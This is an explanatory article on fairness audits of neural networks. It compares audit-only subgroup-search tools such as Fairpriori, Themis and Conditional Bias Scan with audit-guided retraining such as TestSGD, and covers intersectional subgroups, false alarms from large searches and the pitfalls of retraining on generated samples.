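# Retraining neural networks on the biased subgroups a fairness audit finds, compared with auditing alone

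## What a fairness audit measures and what retraining changes

A fairness audit tests whether a predictive model works as well for one group of people as for another, or gives them favourable decisions as often. The auditor runs the model on cases with known outcomes, sorts the results by group and compares them. Many of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to example data. An audit needs only the network's outputs and doesn't change its parameters, but retraining does. If the network makes too many mistakes on one group, developers can retrain it with more data from that group or give more weight to the group's existing data. Whether retraining does more good than only reporting the problem depends partly on what the audit measured.

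A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is a concern. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation. A subgroup is a set of people or inputs that share a combination of attribute values or some other feature. A subgroup is intersectional, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 work, if it combines two or more protected attributes, as with older Hispanic men. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) gives the usual example, that a Black woman's experience of discrimination differs from that of women in general and from that of Black people in general. Subgroups can also be defined by features that aren't social. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing face-analysis models, combines race and age with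 lighting, image quality and facial accessories.

### The measures, worked from one table

In this invented example, a model selects some of 100 job applicants for interview, and the employer later learns which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 36 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Unqualified people selected | 4 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
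| All people selected | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 |

Demographic parity means equal rates of a given prediction across groups. The model selects 50% of each group, so it meets this standard. The true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the model selects, is 90% in group A and 60% in group B. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom it selects, is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 84% overall, 90% in group A and 60% in group B. The 60% figure is the worst-group accuracy. "Accuracy gap" can mean the 30 points between the two groups or the 24 points between the whole population and the worst group. Aslam and colleagues report the 24-point kind, between the population and the worst group.

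Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity, and the table shows the first: a model can select well in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the percentages match. Their second objection is that parity can rule out a perfect model. If 60% of one group and 30% of another will repay a loan, a lender who predicts every case correctly approves 60% and 30%, and so violates it. They proposed equal true and false positive rates instead, which they named equalized odds, and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which asks only for equal true positive rates. (Some later papers attach the name "equal opportunity" to equal false positive rates, so it is safer to look at the formula than the label.)

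The choice has legal consequences. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's consumer and worker protection department, requires auditors to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. They may divide each category's rate by that of the most selected category, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. For the model in the table, this "impact ratio" is 50/50, or 1, the best possible score, even though the model rejects four in ten qualified applicants in group B and one in ten in group A.

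One weakness of accuracy is that it varies with how common the outcome is. For models that look for an enlarged heart, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracy between 0.61 and 0.92 across the subgroups that an automatic search found, but the condition's frequency also varied, from 8% to 61%. The true positive rate, which does not depend on frequency in that way, ranged from 0.98 down to 0.10, meaning that in the worst subgroup the model missed nine in ten patients who had the condition.

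A biased subgroup is one whose value on the chosen measure differs from everyone else's by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of ten points, group B is a biased subgroup by true positive rate but not by selection rate.

### Why single attributes are not enough

An audit that checks sex and then checks race can miss a model that is as unfair as a model can be. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, show this with a toy population. Half the people are blue and half green, half are men and half women, and neither trait has anything to do with the other or with who deserves a positive label. The classifier says yes only to blue men and green women. Its false positive rates are these:

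| | Blue | Green | Both colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The margins of the table are all equal, so an auditor who checks only the margins finds no disparity. Within the table, however, every undeserving blue man is accepted and every undeserving blue woman is rejected. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party.

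Their remedy is to require fairness across a large family of subgroups at once. For each subgroup, they take the share of the whole population that is both in the subgroup and truly negative, and multiply it by the absolute difference between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. The model passes if no product exceeds a limit, γ. The product is zero for men as a whole, because their false positive rate equals the overall rate, but for blue men it is 1/8 × 1/2, or 0.0625.

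The first factor keeps tiny subgroups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the result. But as Gohar and Cheng point out, it also means a small subgroup can be badly harmed yet barely affect the result. If blue men were 1% of the population, half of them were truly negative, and their false positive rate were still 50 points above the average, the product would be 0.0025, which would pass a limit of 0.01.

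Outside toy examples, the pattern is milder but easy to find. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns the favourable label to 50% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 30% of white women and 20% of non-white women. The largest gap between subgroups is 30 points. If the four subgroups are the same size, the gap is 20 points by sex alone and 10 by race alone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an early audit of real products, combined skin type with gender and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Aslam and colleagues found a larger contrast when they included visual conditions. One of their networks classified gender correctly 92.34% of the time on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Its accuracy was 86.59% in the worst single visual condition, bright lighting, and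 65.91% in the worst combination of race, age and visual conditions.

An audit cannot demand equality for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, as Kearns and colleagues observe. An auditor learns nothing by assembling that set afterwards. Auditors therefore need to define subgroups without reference to the model's errors, and each subgroup needs enough members for a stable estimate. Aslam and colleagues set a minimum size, and New York's rule lets auditors leave out categories below 2% of the data. Even with these limits, the number of subgroups can grow fast. Kearns and colleagues note that d protected attributes can define 2^d groups, or 262,144 for eighteen attributes, so auditors use search algorithms.

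### Ordinary training and the small group

Neural networks perform worse on some subgroups partly because of how developers normally train them. Developers run the network on labelled examples, compute a loss for each (a number that grows with the error) and adjust the parameters to lower the average loss, without considering which group each example belongs to. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the standard method and calls it empirical risk minimisation.

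What this means for a minority is a matter of arithmetic, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, set out. If group g supplies n_g of the n training examples and its own average loss is L_g, then

average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × L_g

and each adjustment to the parameters divides up in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues studied the automated scoring of science tests, where high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the data. Take a group of exactly 1%. Cutting its loss from 2 to 1 lowers the overall average by 0.01. If the same change to the parameters costs everyone else slightly more than 0.01 each, the average goes up, and training moves the other way.

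To show the effect clearly, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The background had a spurious correlation with the label, meaning a link that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. An ordinarily trained network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images but 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones. The rare images' low weight in the training average therefore doesn't fully explain the poor worst-group accuracy, because the network fitted those images without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

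A subgroup's small share of the training data does not always make a model less accurate on that subgroup. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a subgroup's share from none to all of the training data while holding the total fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt an already trained network) included any of them. A skin-lesion model lost almost 10% in accuracy on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Developers therefore cannot reliably predict from subgroup counts alone whether a small share will reduce accuracy.

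### Audit, correction and re-audit

The full cycle begins with an audit that finds biased subgroups. Developers then use those subgroups to correct the system, and a re-audit tests the corrected system on the same subgroups and searches for new ones.

An audit-only tool reports its findings but does not change the model. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), a recent example, looks for subgroups with unusual performance and separates systematic error from mere variability. *Gender Shades* also reported findings only. New York's law requires an audit, public information about it and notice to candidates, but does not oblige an employer to alter the tool. Other methods train the model but need someone to name the groups first. One is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a network to minimise the loss of the worst-off group. It becomes audit-guided retraining when an audit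 supplies the groups.

Fairness measures can detect a disparity but can't identify its cause, so an audit's finding alone doesn't determine how to correct it. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this with two credit-scoring scenarios. In one, the score uses a proxy for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it uses income, which differs between the groups and directly predicts repayment. Most people would judge the two differently, but outcome, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both, so any audit that uses only those three variables must give the same result.

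A disparity may not mean that the model is poor. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally when the groups' data differ. For instance, the available information may determine the outcome for most people in one group but barely help predict it in the other. Faulty labels may also cause a disparity. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports lower accuracy for a group after a quarter of its positive cases were deliberately mislabelled. Retraining on more examples with the same faulty labels would hardly help.

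Chen and colleagues sort corrections by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, a developer can change the data by giving some examples more weight or by generating synthetic ones for combinations of group and label that have few examples. During training, the developer can change the objective, as group DRO does. Both approaches require training the network again, in whole or in part, which changes its parameters. Other repairs directly alter a few of the network's internal units or block some of its inputs.

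Corrections made after training adjust the network's decisions without changing the network itself. Hardt and colleagues, for example, set a separate cut-off score for each group, which requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. In the hiring table, a lower cut-off for group B would admit more of its qualified applicants but probably also more of its unqualified ones, because the network would be no better at telling them apart. Retraining might improve its ability to do so.

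Retraining can also make a model worse for some groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if a model minimises the average loss, any model with different group losses must do worse on at least one group. Otherwise the new model's average loss would be below the minimum. Real networks seldom reach that minimum on the population they are used on, so retraining can still help some groups without harming others, but this isn't guaranteed.

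A retrained network needs a second audit because overall accuracy can hide a drop in one subgroup. Aslam and colleagues applied group DRO, a method meant to raise worst-group accuracy, to a network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Worst-group accuracy instead fell from 91.43% to 89.62%, while overall accuracy barely moved, from 98.94% to 98.67%. They used a single random seed, so a drop of that size could be chance. Their re-audit uses the same subgroup definitions as the first audit, so it can find a new weakness in those subgroups but would miss one that depends on a feature outside the definitions.

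## How audit-only tools search for biased subgroups

Most audit-only tools work on a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, such as sex, race or age band. Images have no such columns and need other methods. The auditor adds the model's prediction for each person and, for most fairness measures, the true outcome. The tool then lists possible subgroups, discards those that are too small, calculates the chosen measure for each remaining subgroup and compares it with the value for everyone.

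### Listing subgroups and discarding the small ones

A subgroup in such a table is usually a set of conditions, such as "female and under 25". For each attribute, a subgroup can require one value or allow any value. Twenty attributes with two values each therefore define 3^20 − 1 subgroups, or about 3.5 billion. If the auditor allows at most three conditions, 9,920 remain: 40 with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is computationally hard in the worst case, so practical tools take shortcuts.

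Audit tools usually shorten the search by setting a minimum group size. Adding a condition can remove people from a group but can't add any, so if fewer than 10% of the rows are Asian, fewer than 10% are Asian women. The Apriori algorithm, which finds items that often occur together in a database, relies on this. It counts the rows that meet each single condition and drops the conditions that fall below the minimum. It then combines the remaining conditions into pairs, repeats the process, and goes on to triples, so it never has to count a group that contains a condition it has already dropped. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) adapts Apriori to find subgroups with large gaps, using only attributes that people cannot change.

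Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024) built Fairpriori, an audit-only tool that uses the same algorithm. By default, it reports only groups that make up at least 50% of the data and are defined by at most two conditions. They tested it on records of 6,171 American defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They used their own small model to predict which defendants were at low risk. With the 50% minimum, Fairpriori returned three groups: men, African-Americans and people aged 25 to 45. With a 25% minimum, it also returned Caucasians and four groups defined by two conditions each.

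Neither women as a whole nor any subgroup of women was large enough to appear in either list, because women were only 19.0% of the rows. African-American women were 8.9%, by subtraction, so even a 10% minimum, the lowest in Zhou and colleagues' tests, would have excluded them. Yet they numbered about 549, enough for a fairly stable estimate. A minimum set as a share of the data can exclude a subgroup that is large enough to measure, and a minimum number of people would avoid this.

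### A numerator and a denominator for each group

Fairpriori calculates the measure while it counts the groups. Every measure it supports is a fraction, so each row adds one to the numerator and denominator, one to the denominator only, or nothing. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with predictive parity, which requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in every group:

| Person | Group | Prediction | True outcome | Adds to denominator? | Adds to numerator? |
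|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | Caucasian woman | Positive | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Asian man | Positive | Negative | Yes | No |
| Cam | Asian man | Positive | Positive | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | Asian man | Negative | Negative | No | No |

The value is 2/3 (about 67%) across all four people and 1/2 (50%) for Asian men. Fairpriori subtracts the overall value from the group's value and reports a difference of about −17 percentage points.

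An auditor should check the formula behind each metric's name. Fairpriori's "predictive equality" divides false positives by all positive predictions, while the usual false positive rate divides them by all truly negative cases. Ben is the only false positive in the table. Fairpriori's formula gives 1/3 for the whole table, but the usual one gives 1/2 because Ben and Dan are the only truly negative cases.

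On the COMPAS records, with a 25% minimum, Fairpriori gave these results for two measures:

| Subgroup | Share of rows | Labelled low risk | Low-risk labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| Men | 81.0% | 54.5% | 76.2% |
| Aged 25–45 | 57.2% | 61.4% | 73.4% |
| African-American | 51.4% | 37.6% | 69.5% |
| Caucasian | 34.1% | 70.7% | 79.6% |
| Men aged 25–45 | 46.1% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
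| African-American men | 42.5% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| African-Americans aged 25–45 | 30.8% | 46.6% | 66.6% |
| Caucasian men | 26.3% | 69.7% | 80.9% |

African-American men do badly on both measures. The model labelled fewer of them low risk, and it was wrong more often when it did. Zhou and colleagues interpret both results as showing that the model is more likely to class these men as reoffenders. This seems mistaken for the second result, because the last column covers only people the model labelled low risk. A developer who could only move the cut-off score would have to label more African-American men low risk to close the first gap, but probably fewer to close the second.

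Fairpriori does not change the model, but its output could guide retraining. Each subgroup is defined by an explicit rule, so a developer can find every training example that fits the rule and give those examples more weight or collect more like them. *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a more recent toolkit for tabular data, also returns readable subgroups, partly so that developers can tailor a correction to the affected group.

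### How fast the search runs

Zhou and colleagues timed Fairpriori against three older tools. On the COMPAS records, searching for subgroups defined by up to three conditions and containing at least 10% of the records, Fairpriori took 0.068 seconds and one of the older tools, Themis, took 330.66 seconds. Much of that gap comes from the test set-up, which made Themis call a separate program that reread the data for each query. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two programs could make Themis faster.

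The comparison with TestSGD, which also uses Apriori but goes on to generate examples for retraining, is more informative. It used 101,762 hospital records of diabetes patients, with 20 attributes:

| Minimum size | Most conditions | Fairpriori | TestSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5.59 s | 5.48 s |
| 50% | 2 | 5.63 s | 22.81 s |
| 30% | 3 | 7.50 s | 171.66 s |
| 10% | 3 | 28.72 s | 3,518.86 s |

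TestSGD estimates each rate by sampling inside and outside the group, whereas Fairpriori adds up counts it already has. But in the last setting, which produces 2,783 subgroups, Kearns and colleagues' auditor was faster than Fairpriori, taking 16.66 seconds against 27.06 on a measure that both support. Apriori's running time can grow exponentially as the minimum group size falls, so Fairpriori is weakest when searching for small groups.

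### Other ways to search, and what they return

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, which needs a program it can run and a description of valid inputs, but no true outcomes. To test race, Themis runs the program on inputs that have the same race and random values for the other attributes, and records the share of positive decisions. It repeats this for every other race. The score is the highest share minus the lowest. If a lender's software approves 65% of applicants in the group with the highest rate and 23% in the group with the lowest, the score is 42 percentage points.

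Themis also skips part of the search, but in the opposite direction from Apriori. If the software approves 65% of a group and Themis splits that group by age, at least one part must have an approval rate of 65% or more. Adding an attribute therefore can't narrow the gap. Once the gap for race alone exceeds the threshold, Themis doesn't need to test race and age together. Across twenty programs, this cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849, though a few programs account for most of that average. One search shrank from 7,033,150 tests to 672, while several shrank by less than half.

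Themis can also measure how often changing only a protected attribute flips the decision. In one program designed to prevent gender discrimination, changing gender flipped the decision for 11.27% of inputs. The program's gender gap was only 0.52 points because the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out.

Neither score helps much in choosing training data. Zhou and colleagues report that, on the COMPAS records, Themis returned "sex, age" with a gap of 59.8%, but not which combinations of sex and age were at the two ends of that gap. A developer would have to run another search to find them. Themis also generates people at random by default, so a gap may involve combinations that are rare among real applicants, although users can supply a more realistic set.

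FairVis (Cabrera, Epperson et al., 2019) relies more on the user. It first divides the data into clusters of similar people with K-means, a standard method. The user chooses the number of clusters, and a smaller number gives larger, less distinct groups. To describe a cluster, FairVis calculates the entropy of each feature, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the cluster with each value. Entropy is zero if everyone has the same value. With natural logarithms, the entropy of sex is about 0.06 in a cluster that is 99% male and 0.69 in one split evenly. FairVis lists the most uniform features first and sorts the clusters by a measure the user selects. The user can hide small clusters, compare similar ones and see how many positive cases each contains. The number of positive cases matters because accuracy varies with how common the outcome is.

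The user can save a chosen subgroup, with its make-up and results, to a file that a developer could use in retraining. A cluster is harder to use than a rule, though, because a description such as "mostly male, mostly married" doesn't determine whether an unmarried man belongs. To assign new examples, the developer must either keep the clustering model or replace the cluster with an approximate rule.

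Conditional Bias Scan makes a more specific comparison. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), Boxer, McFowland and Neill have the auditor name a protected class, such as Black defendants, and then search within it for the subgroup that the model treats most differently from comparable people outside the class. The scan first estimates the result each member of the class would have if class made no difference. For this it fits a statistical model to people outside the class, giving more weight to those who resemble its members. Each possible subgroup then gets a score for how far its actual results depart from these estimates. For yes-or-no results, the score of subgroup S is

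F(S) = max over q of Σ [I_i log q − log(1 − Î_i + q Î_i)]

where the sum runs over the members of S, I_i is the actual result (1 or 0), Î_i is the estimated probability, and q is the factor by which the odds differ from the estimate. Because each member adds to the sum, a moderate disparity across a thousand people can outscore an extreme one across two.

A subgroup can include several values of an attribute, such as "no prior offences or one to five". An attribute with n values has 2^n − 1 possible sets of values, but because of the score's form, the scan needs to evaluate at most 2n − 1 of them to find the highest-scoring one. For ten values, that is 19 sets instead of 1,023. The scan chooses the best set for one attribute at a time until the score stops rising. It then restarts from random points, because the first subgroup it settles on may not have the highest score overall.

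On COMPAS's own risk scores, the scan flagged Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black men high risk, compared with 19% of other men. This gap was only three points wider than the known gap between Black defendants of both sexes and other defendants, which was 42% to 20%. The scan's score gives little weight to disparities in tiny groups. In one scan, the most extreme disparity was 100% against 0%, but it compared two people with one and scored only 1.67, while the disparity for Black men scored 100.9.

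The output is a readable rule with a score and a significance test, so it could guide retraining as directly as Fairpriori's. Boxer and colleagues deliberately offer no correction, partly because they don't want to imply that changing the model is the main answer to every disparity. Their simulations also give reason for care, because scans based on error rates still flagged a subgroup when it had a higher true rate of the outcome and the predictions were accurate.

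### Why a long search produces false alarms

Suppose an auditor tests 100 separate groups of 50 people, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on every group. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a group's measured accuracy and its true accuracy, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points. Any one group has about a 2.5% chance of scoring 80% or less, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 92%. The worst group will therefore score close to 80% by chance alone, and a developer who retrained on it would be correcting a problem that doesn't exist. If the auditor flagged every group that scored at least five points below average, about 12 of the 100 would be flagged.

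Summary measures have the same weakness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity across groups, including the gap between best and worst, tend to come out too high. For the variance between groups they give the exact relation:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example, the true variance between groups is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0018, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The measured gap between the best and worst groups averages about 20 points. In a widely used US income dataset, Lum and colleagues found a disparity that was statistically significant by the usual measures but not after they corrected for this effect. They warn that retraining in response to such a result would probably make the model less useful for every group.

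Fairpriori calculates exact values instead of sampling, which Zhou and colleagues consider an advantage. The values are exact for the people in the dataset, but those people are usually a sample of the population on which the model will be used. With a minimum group size of 10% and 101,762 hospital records, each group has over 10,000 members, so chance has little effect on the values. It has a much larger effect in small datasets or with low minimums. A metric may also use only part of a group, as the true positive rate does by using only truly positive cases. One benchmark in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) had 19.9 training examples for each subgroup audited, but only 4.9 with a positive label.

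### Fresh data, corrections and larger groups

The simplest remedy is to test the suspicious subgroup on people who were not part of the search. If the auditor takes the worst of the 100 groups and tests the model on 50 new members, the expected accuracy is again 90%, and the chance of a score of 80% or less is again 2.5%. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, suggest splitting the audit data in two when the number of possible subgroups is unlimited. The auditor uses one part to find a short list of subgroups and the other to test them. Neither part should include data the model saw in training. Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. If the 50 people in a group are split evenly, the standard error for each half is 6.0 points instead of 4.2.

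An auditor can instead require stronger evidence before flagging a group. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, so a 5% risk across 100 groups allows 0.05% for each. In the example, a group of 50 would need at least 14 errors, or an accuracy of 72% or less, to be flagged. This nearly eliminates false alarms but also misses real problems. If one group's true accuracy were 80%, the audit would fail to flag it almost nine times in ten.

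Cherian and Candès use a less strict standard, controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. Each group gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if its disparity were within the tolerance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no greater than k/m times the chosen rate. It flags that group and all those before it. On the COMPAS data, Cherian and Candès set the rate at 10% and looked for false positive rates more than five points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, and among African-American defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure but calculates the p-values differently.

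Conditional Bias Scan tests significance for the search as a whole. It repeatedly shuffles the labels that mark who belongs to the protected class, reruns the entire scan and records the highest score. These scores show how high the best score tends to be when class makes no difference. The real result is significant at the 5% level if it is higher than 95% of them. Boxer and colleagues prefer this to the Bonferroni correction because it detects more real biases, but it multiplies the running time by the number of repetitions.

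How strict an audit's test should be depends on how its findings will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers one test for certifying a violation, where the main concern is a false accusation, and another for early screening, where missing a problem is worse. The certification test puts a lower limit on the likely disparity. If that limit is above zero but below the tolerance, the evidence supports a real difference but not an unacceptable one. Retraining is expensive and can harm other groups, so a subgroup should probably meet the stricter standard before it is used to guide retraining. A looser test is enough for deciding where to collect more data.

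Larger groups also reduce false alarms. At 90% accuracy, the standard error falls from 4.2 points with 50 people to 1.3 with 500. Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. In the income dataset, some combinations of race and sex have fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a measure called Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which needs fewer samples than evaluating every subgroup separately. But no measure can estimate a model's accuracy for a group from one person, so an auditor who wants to include the smallest groups needs more data on them.

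## Retraining on samples generated from a discovered subgroup

*TESTSGD* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) was an early attempt to combine subgroup discovery with retraining neural networks. The method is designed to find the subgroup whose predictions differ most from everyone else's, generate artificial members of that subgroup and retrain the network with them included. Zhang and Wang applied it to eight networks. Six use tabular data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year (Census Income), whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit (Bank Marketing), whether an applicant is a good credit risk (German Credit), whether a defendant's risk of reoffending is high (COMPAS), whether a law student will pass the bar exam (Law School) and whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime (Crime). The other two classify Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or not and IMDB film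 reviews as positive or negative. Retraining narrowed the measured gap in all eight, but in several cases it did so by giving the better-off group worse predictions.

### How TestSGD defines a subgroup

Each rule in TestSGD limits one protected attribute. For a categorical attribute such as race, a rule accepts some but not all of the values, so five races give 2^5 − 2, or 30, rules. For a numerical attribute, TestSGD divides the range into ten equal intervals, and a rule accepts one interval or several adjacent ones. A subgroup is everyone who satisfies a rule for one or more attributes, such as white men aged 40 to 59. Two sexes, five races and ten age intervals allow 5,114 subgroups. Because a rule can combine categories, the search can return groups that an auditor would be unlikely to name in advance. On Census Income, the top result was men aged 40 to 79 who were white or Asian–Pacific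 Islander.

The search considers only subgroups that contain at least 5% of the training records, and changing this minimum can change which subgroup has the largest gap. On Law School, the worst subgroup was Black men with a 1% minimum (a gap of 16.3 percentage points), Asian or Black men with a 5% minimum (15.0 points), and Asian or white men with a 10% minimum (1.0 point). An auditor who chose 10% would have seen almost no disparity. On COMPAS, the largest gap fell from 62.4 points to 43.9 when the minimum rose from 5% to 10%, and at 20% the search returned no subgroups. The 20% result is hard to explain, since men alone made up 81.0% of the COMPAS records that Zhou and colleagues used. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what minimum is reasonable.

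For text, a rule requires one or more specific identity terms from a list of 48 covering gender, race, religion and age. The minimum size requirement is much looser here, because a comment counts towards the rule "gay" and "taoist" if it contains any gender term and any religion term. The rule can therefore qualify even if hardly any real comment contains both words.

### The score and its margin of error

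The group fairness score compares how often the network makes a given prediction inside and outside the subgroup:

score = | P(prediction | in the subgroup) − P(prediction | not in the subgroup) |

This is a test of demographic parity, so it needs no true outcomes.

TestSGD's scores are larger than Fairpriori's for the same disparity because TestSGD compares a group with the people outside it, while Fairpriori's baseline includes the group. When Zhou and colleagues ran TestSGD on their COMPAS model, African-American men scored 0.33, with a margin of 0.04. Fairpriori's gap for the same men was only 19 points. The rate of low-risk labels among people outside the group works out at about 70%, which is 34 points above the men's rate.

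Zhou and colleagues also point out that the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the network favours the subgroup. The score can hide errors in the data as well. For Bank Marketing, Zhang and Wang list positive predictions for 4.7% of clients aged 10 to 59, 26.6% of those aged 10 to 69 and 3.3% of those aged 10 to 89. These figures can't all be right unless most of the bank's clients are 70 or older. Zhang and Wang probably swapped the rates inside and outside the 10 to 69 group, which would not change the score.

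A subgroup may have few real members, so TestSGD generates more. It picks a real record that fits the subgroup and changes only one unprotected attribute, chosen at random, raising or lowering it by 1 for a whole number or 0.01 for a decimal. TestSGD generates records outside the subgroup in the same way and runs the network on both sets. For text, it replaces one identity term with another from the same category, such as "lesbian" with "gay".

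It starts with 1,000 samples on each side. If p is the rate inside the subgroup, q the rate outside and n the number of samples on each side, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) + 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

In Zhang and Wang's example, the network predicts a high income for 283 of 1,000 generated white men aged 40 to 59 and for 91 of 1,000 other people. The score is the difference between the two rates, 28.3% − 9.1% = 19.2%. Its margin is about 4.6 points, the sum of about 2.8 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. TestSGD stops here because the margin is no more than 5 points. If the margin were larger, it would generate more samples, up to about 1,540 from each group, which is enough even when both rates are 50%.

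Each part of the margin has 95% confidence, and Zhang and Wang multiply the two levels to get 90.25% confidence for the score. This is cautious, since the usual formula for the difference between two independent samples gives a margin of only 3.3 points at 95% confidence.

The generated samples aren't independent. German Credit has 600 records in this experiment, so a subgroup at the 5% minimum has 30 real people, and 1,000 samples would include about 33 slightly altered copies of each. TestSGD's formula treats the 1,000 samples as separate people, which gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for a rate of 72.5%. With 30 separate people, the margin would be about 16 points. Generating more copies makes the estimate more precise for those 30 people and their near neighbours, but provides little information about other members of the subgroup. Zhang and Wang also don't adjust the margin for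 the number of subgroups searched, which was 1,590 on COMPAS, so the highest scores are likely to be somewhat inflated.

### Comparison with Themis and FairFictPlay

Zhang and Wang ran two older tools, Themis by Galhotra and colleagues and the auditor FairFictPlay by Kearns and colleagues, on the six networks that use tabular data.

| Network | TestSGD | Themis | FairFictPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 20.2% | 26.6% | 13.9% |
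| Bank Marketing | 38.2% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| German Credit | 21.9% | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| COMPAS | 62.4% | 67.3% | 22.4% |
| Law School | 15.0% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Crime | 60.7% | No result in 24 hours | 38.8% |

TestSGD's scores and FairFictPlay's measure different things. According to Zhou and colleagues, FairFictPlay compares false positive or false negative rates, which depend on true outcomes, while TestSGD compares how often groups receive a given prediction. TestSGD's higher scores therefore don't support Zhang and Wang's conclusion that it finds more discrimination than FairFictPlay.

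Themis measures the gap in a prediction's rate between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. On the same population, its score should never be lower than TestSGD's, because dividing people into smaller groups can't narrow that gap. But Themis scored lower on three of the five networks where it finished, probably because the tools tested different people. Themis generates people at random by default, while TestSGD makes small changes to real records.

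TestSGD's clearer advantage is that its rules are short enough to read, and a program can use them directly to generate new members of a subgroup. FairFictPlay defined its subgroups with linear functions of all the protected attributes, which are hard to interpret, and Zhou and colleagues received its result as a list of ones and zeros marking who belonged.

### How the correction works

TestSGD corrects only the subgroup with the highest score. It generates members of that subgroup with the same small changes as before, runs the original network on them and keeps those that receive the less typical label. On COMPAS, for example, the network rarely labelled men over 40 who were Hispanic or of "other" race as high risk, so TestSGD kept generated men whom the network did label high risk. It adds these samples to the training data, with the network's own predictions as their labels, and trains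 the network again. (Other tools retrain on artificial individuals whose prediction flips when only a protected attribute changes.)

Zhang and Wang started with 50 extra samples and increased the number to as much as 10% of the original dataset, looking for the lowest score they could reach without reducing accuracy. They then measured the same subgroup's score again.

Adding generated samples can greatly change the share of high-risk labels in a small subgroup. As a rough calculation, suppose the subgroup has 350 of about 7,000 COMPAS records, the 5% minimum, and 72 of them (about 21%) are labelled high risk. Adding 700 generated records of men, all labelled high risk, raises the share to 772 of 1,050, or 74%. A network trained on these records will label many more such men high risk, regardless of their actual risk.

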